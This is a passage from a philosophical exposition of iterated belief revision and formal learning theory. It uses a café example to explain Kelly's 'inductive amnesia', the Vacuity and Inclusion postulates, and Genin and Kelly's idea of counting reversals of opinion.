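Formal learning theory judges a method by whether it leads to the truth. The encyclopedia entry *Formal Learning Theory* describes the field as the study of how an agent should use its observations to reach conclusions that are both correct and informative. Kevin Kelly (1999) applies this standard to repeated revision in *Iterated Belief Revision, Reliability, and Inductive Amnesia*. He shows that rules based on strict ideas of minimal change can suffer from "inductive amnesia", meaning that they can predict the future only if they cannot remember the past.

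The following example is not Kelly's. A café is either open or closed on each of two days, Monday and Tuesday. Lena observes it on both days and needs to end up with the right beliefs about both. She expects it to be the same on both days, so "open, open" and "closed, closed" start at rank 0 and the two mixed worlds start at rank 1. On Monday she finds it open.

| Monday, Tuesday | At first | After Monday: natural | Conditioning, firmness 1 | Conditioning, firmness 2 | Lexicographic |
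|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open, closed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Closed, closed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Closed, open | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Belief about Monday if Tuesday is "closed"** | | Closed | None | Open | Open |

On Tuesday she finds it closed. Under natural revision, she concludes that it was closed on Monday too, although she saw that it was open. No further evidence about Monday will arrive, so she never corrects the mistake. Restrained revision, which kept the belief that the animal was red, leads to the same false conclusion here. Lexicographic revision avoids the mistake whatever ranking she starts with, and conditioning avoids it if she accepts Monday's observation firmly enough. DP1 to DP4 permit the forgetting, as they did in the case of the red bird.

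Changing the starting ranking does not solve the problem for natural revision. No ranking lets Lena predict Tuesday's result after either observation on Monday and also remember Monday after either observation on Tuesday. If she ranks all four worlds equally, she remembers Monday but predicts nothing about Tuesday. After Monday, natural revision moves only the predicted world to the front. If the prediction fails, two worlds fit Tuesday's observation, and they are still in their original order. To remember Monday, Lena must have started with the world that fits both observations ahead of the other.

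- Suppose she predicts "open" for Tuesday whatever happens on Monday. To remember an open Monday after a closed Tuesday, she needs "open, closed" ahead of "closed, closed". To remember a closed Monday, she needs the reverse. Predicting "closed" in both cases leads to the same conflict.
- Suppose she predicts that Tuesday will be like Monday. Her predictions put "open, open" ahead of "open, closed", and "closed, closed" ahead of "closed, open". Her memory requires "open, closed" ahead of "closed, closed", and "closed, open" ahead of "open, open". These four requirements form a circle. Predicting the opposite of Monday leads to another circle.

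### Convergence and Vacuity

The eight postulates affect what an agent can learn over time. Suppose the café either stays open every day forever or closes for good at some point, and Lena checks it daily. She solves the problem if she eventually settles on the true answer in either case. This is easy if the café closes, because she will see that it has closed. If it never closes, no number of observations will rule out a later closure.

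Suppose an agent observes each day whether a café is still open, and she satisfies Inclusion and Vacuity at every step, so that observations compatible with her beliefs only expand them. If she starts with the belief that the café will close some day, she keeps that belief however long it stays open. If she starts with no opinion about the café, she never forms one about its future. To reach the truth, she must already believe, for some number of days n, that if the café is open for the first n days, it will stay open. If an agent starts without any such belief and concludes after 100 open days that the café will stay open, she violates Inclusion but can reach the truth whether or not the café ever closes.

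AGM is compatible with success here, since Lena can start by believing that the café will never close and change her mind if it does. But the postulates don't require her to start there. Genin and Kelly, in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness* (published in full in 2019), connect such choices to Ockham's razor. In their sense, "it never closes" is simpler than "it closes some day", because if the first is true, observation will never refute the second. An agent that starts with the more complex answer must at some point switch to the simpler one, in case that is true. If the café then closes, the agent has to switch back to its first answer. An agent that starts with the simpler answer needs at most one change of mind. Genin and Kelly therefore judge methods by the reversals and cycles of opinion they produce before reaching the truth, and defend weakened versions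 of the AGM principles on this basis.

Counting reversals also helps with an old objection to convergence as a standard. *Means-Ends Epistemology* discusses convergence as an ideal of inquiry that may never yield certainty but eventually settles on the truth. Critics object that this standard allows any behaviour in the short run. An agent could believe anything about the café for a thousand days and still converge later. A limit on unnecessary changes of mind rules out some of that behaviour, though it doesn't specify how soon the agent should reach its final answer.

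### Coherence instead of reliability

A defender of AGM can reply that the postulates concern coherence and were never meant to guarantee truth. Logic doesn't guarantee it either, since a person can reason perfectly from false premises. This is a good reply to the charge that AGM allows Lena to believe for ever that the café will close. Her starting beliefs are at fault, and an agent with probabilities can go wrong in the same way if it starts out certain of something false. The reply also answers the charge of amnesia, because lexicographic revision satisfies all eight postulates and retains the information from Monday. Kelly's result gives a reason to reject certain rules for repeated revision, but not the eight postulates.

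The reply is weaker where a postulate forbids something that helps an agent find the truth. The agent that waits 100 days before drawing a conclusion has beliefs that are consistent and closed under consequence on every day. If it is incoherent by AGM's standards, the incoherence must lie in how its beliefs on different days fit together, and the defender has to explain what is wrong with how they fit. Appealing to coherence with the agent's probabilities would not help, because your changes of mind about the bag of balls fit a single assignment of probabilities, revised by conditioning throughout, and still violate Vacuity.
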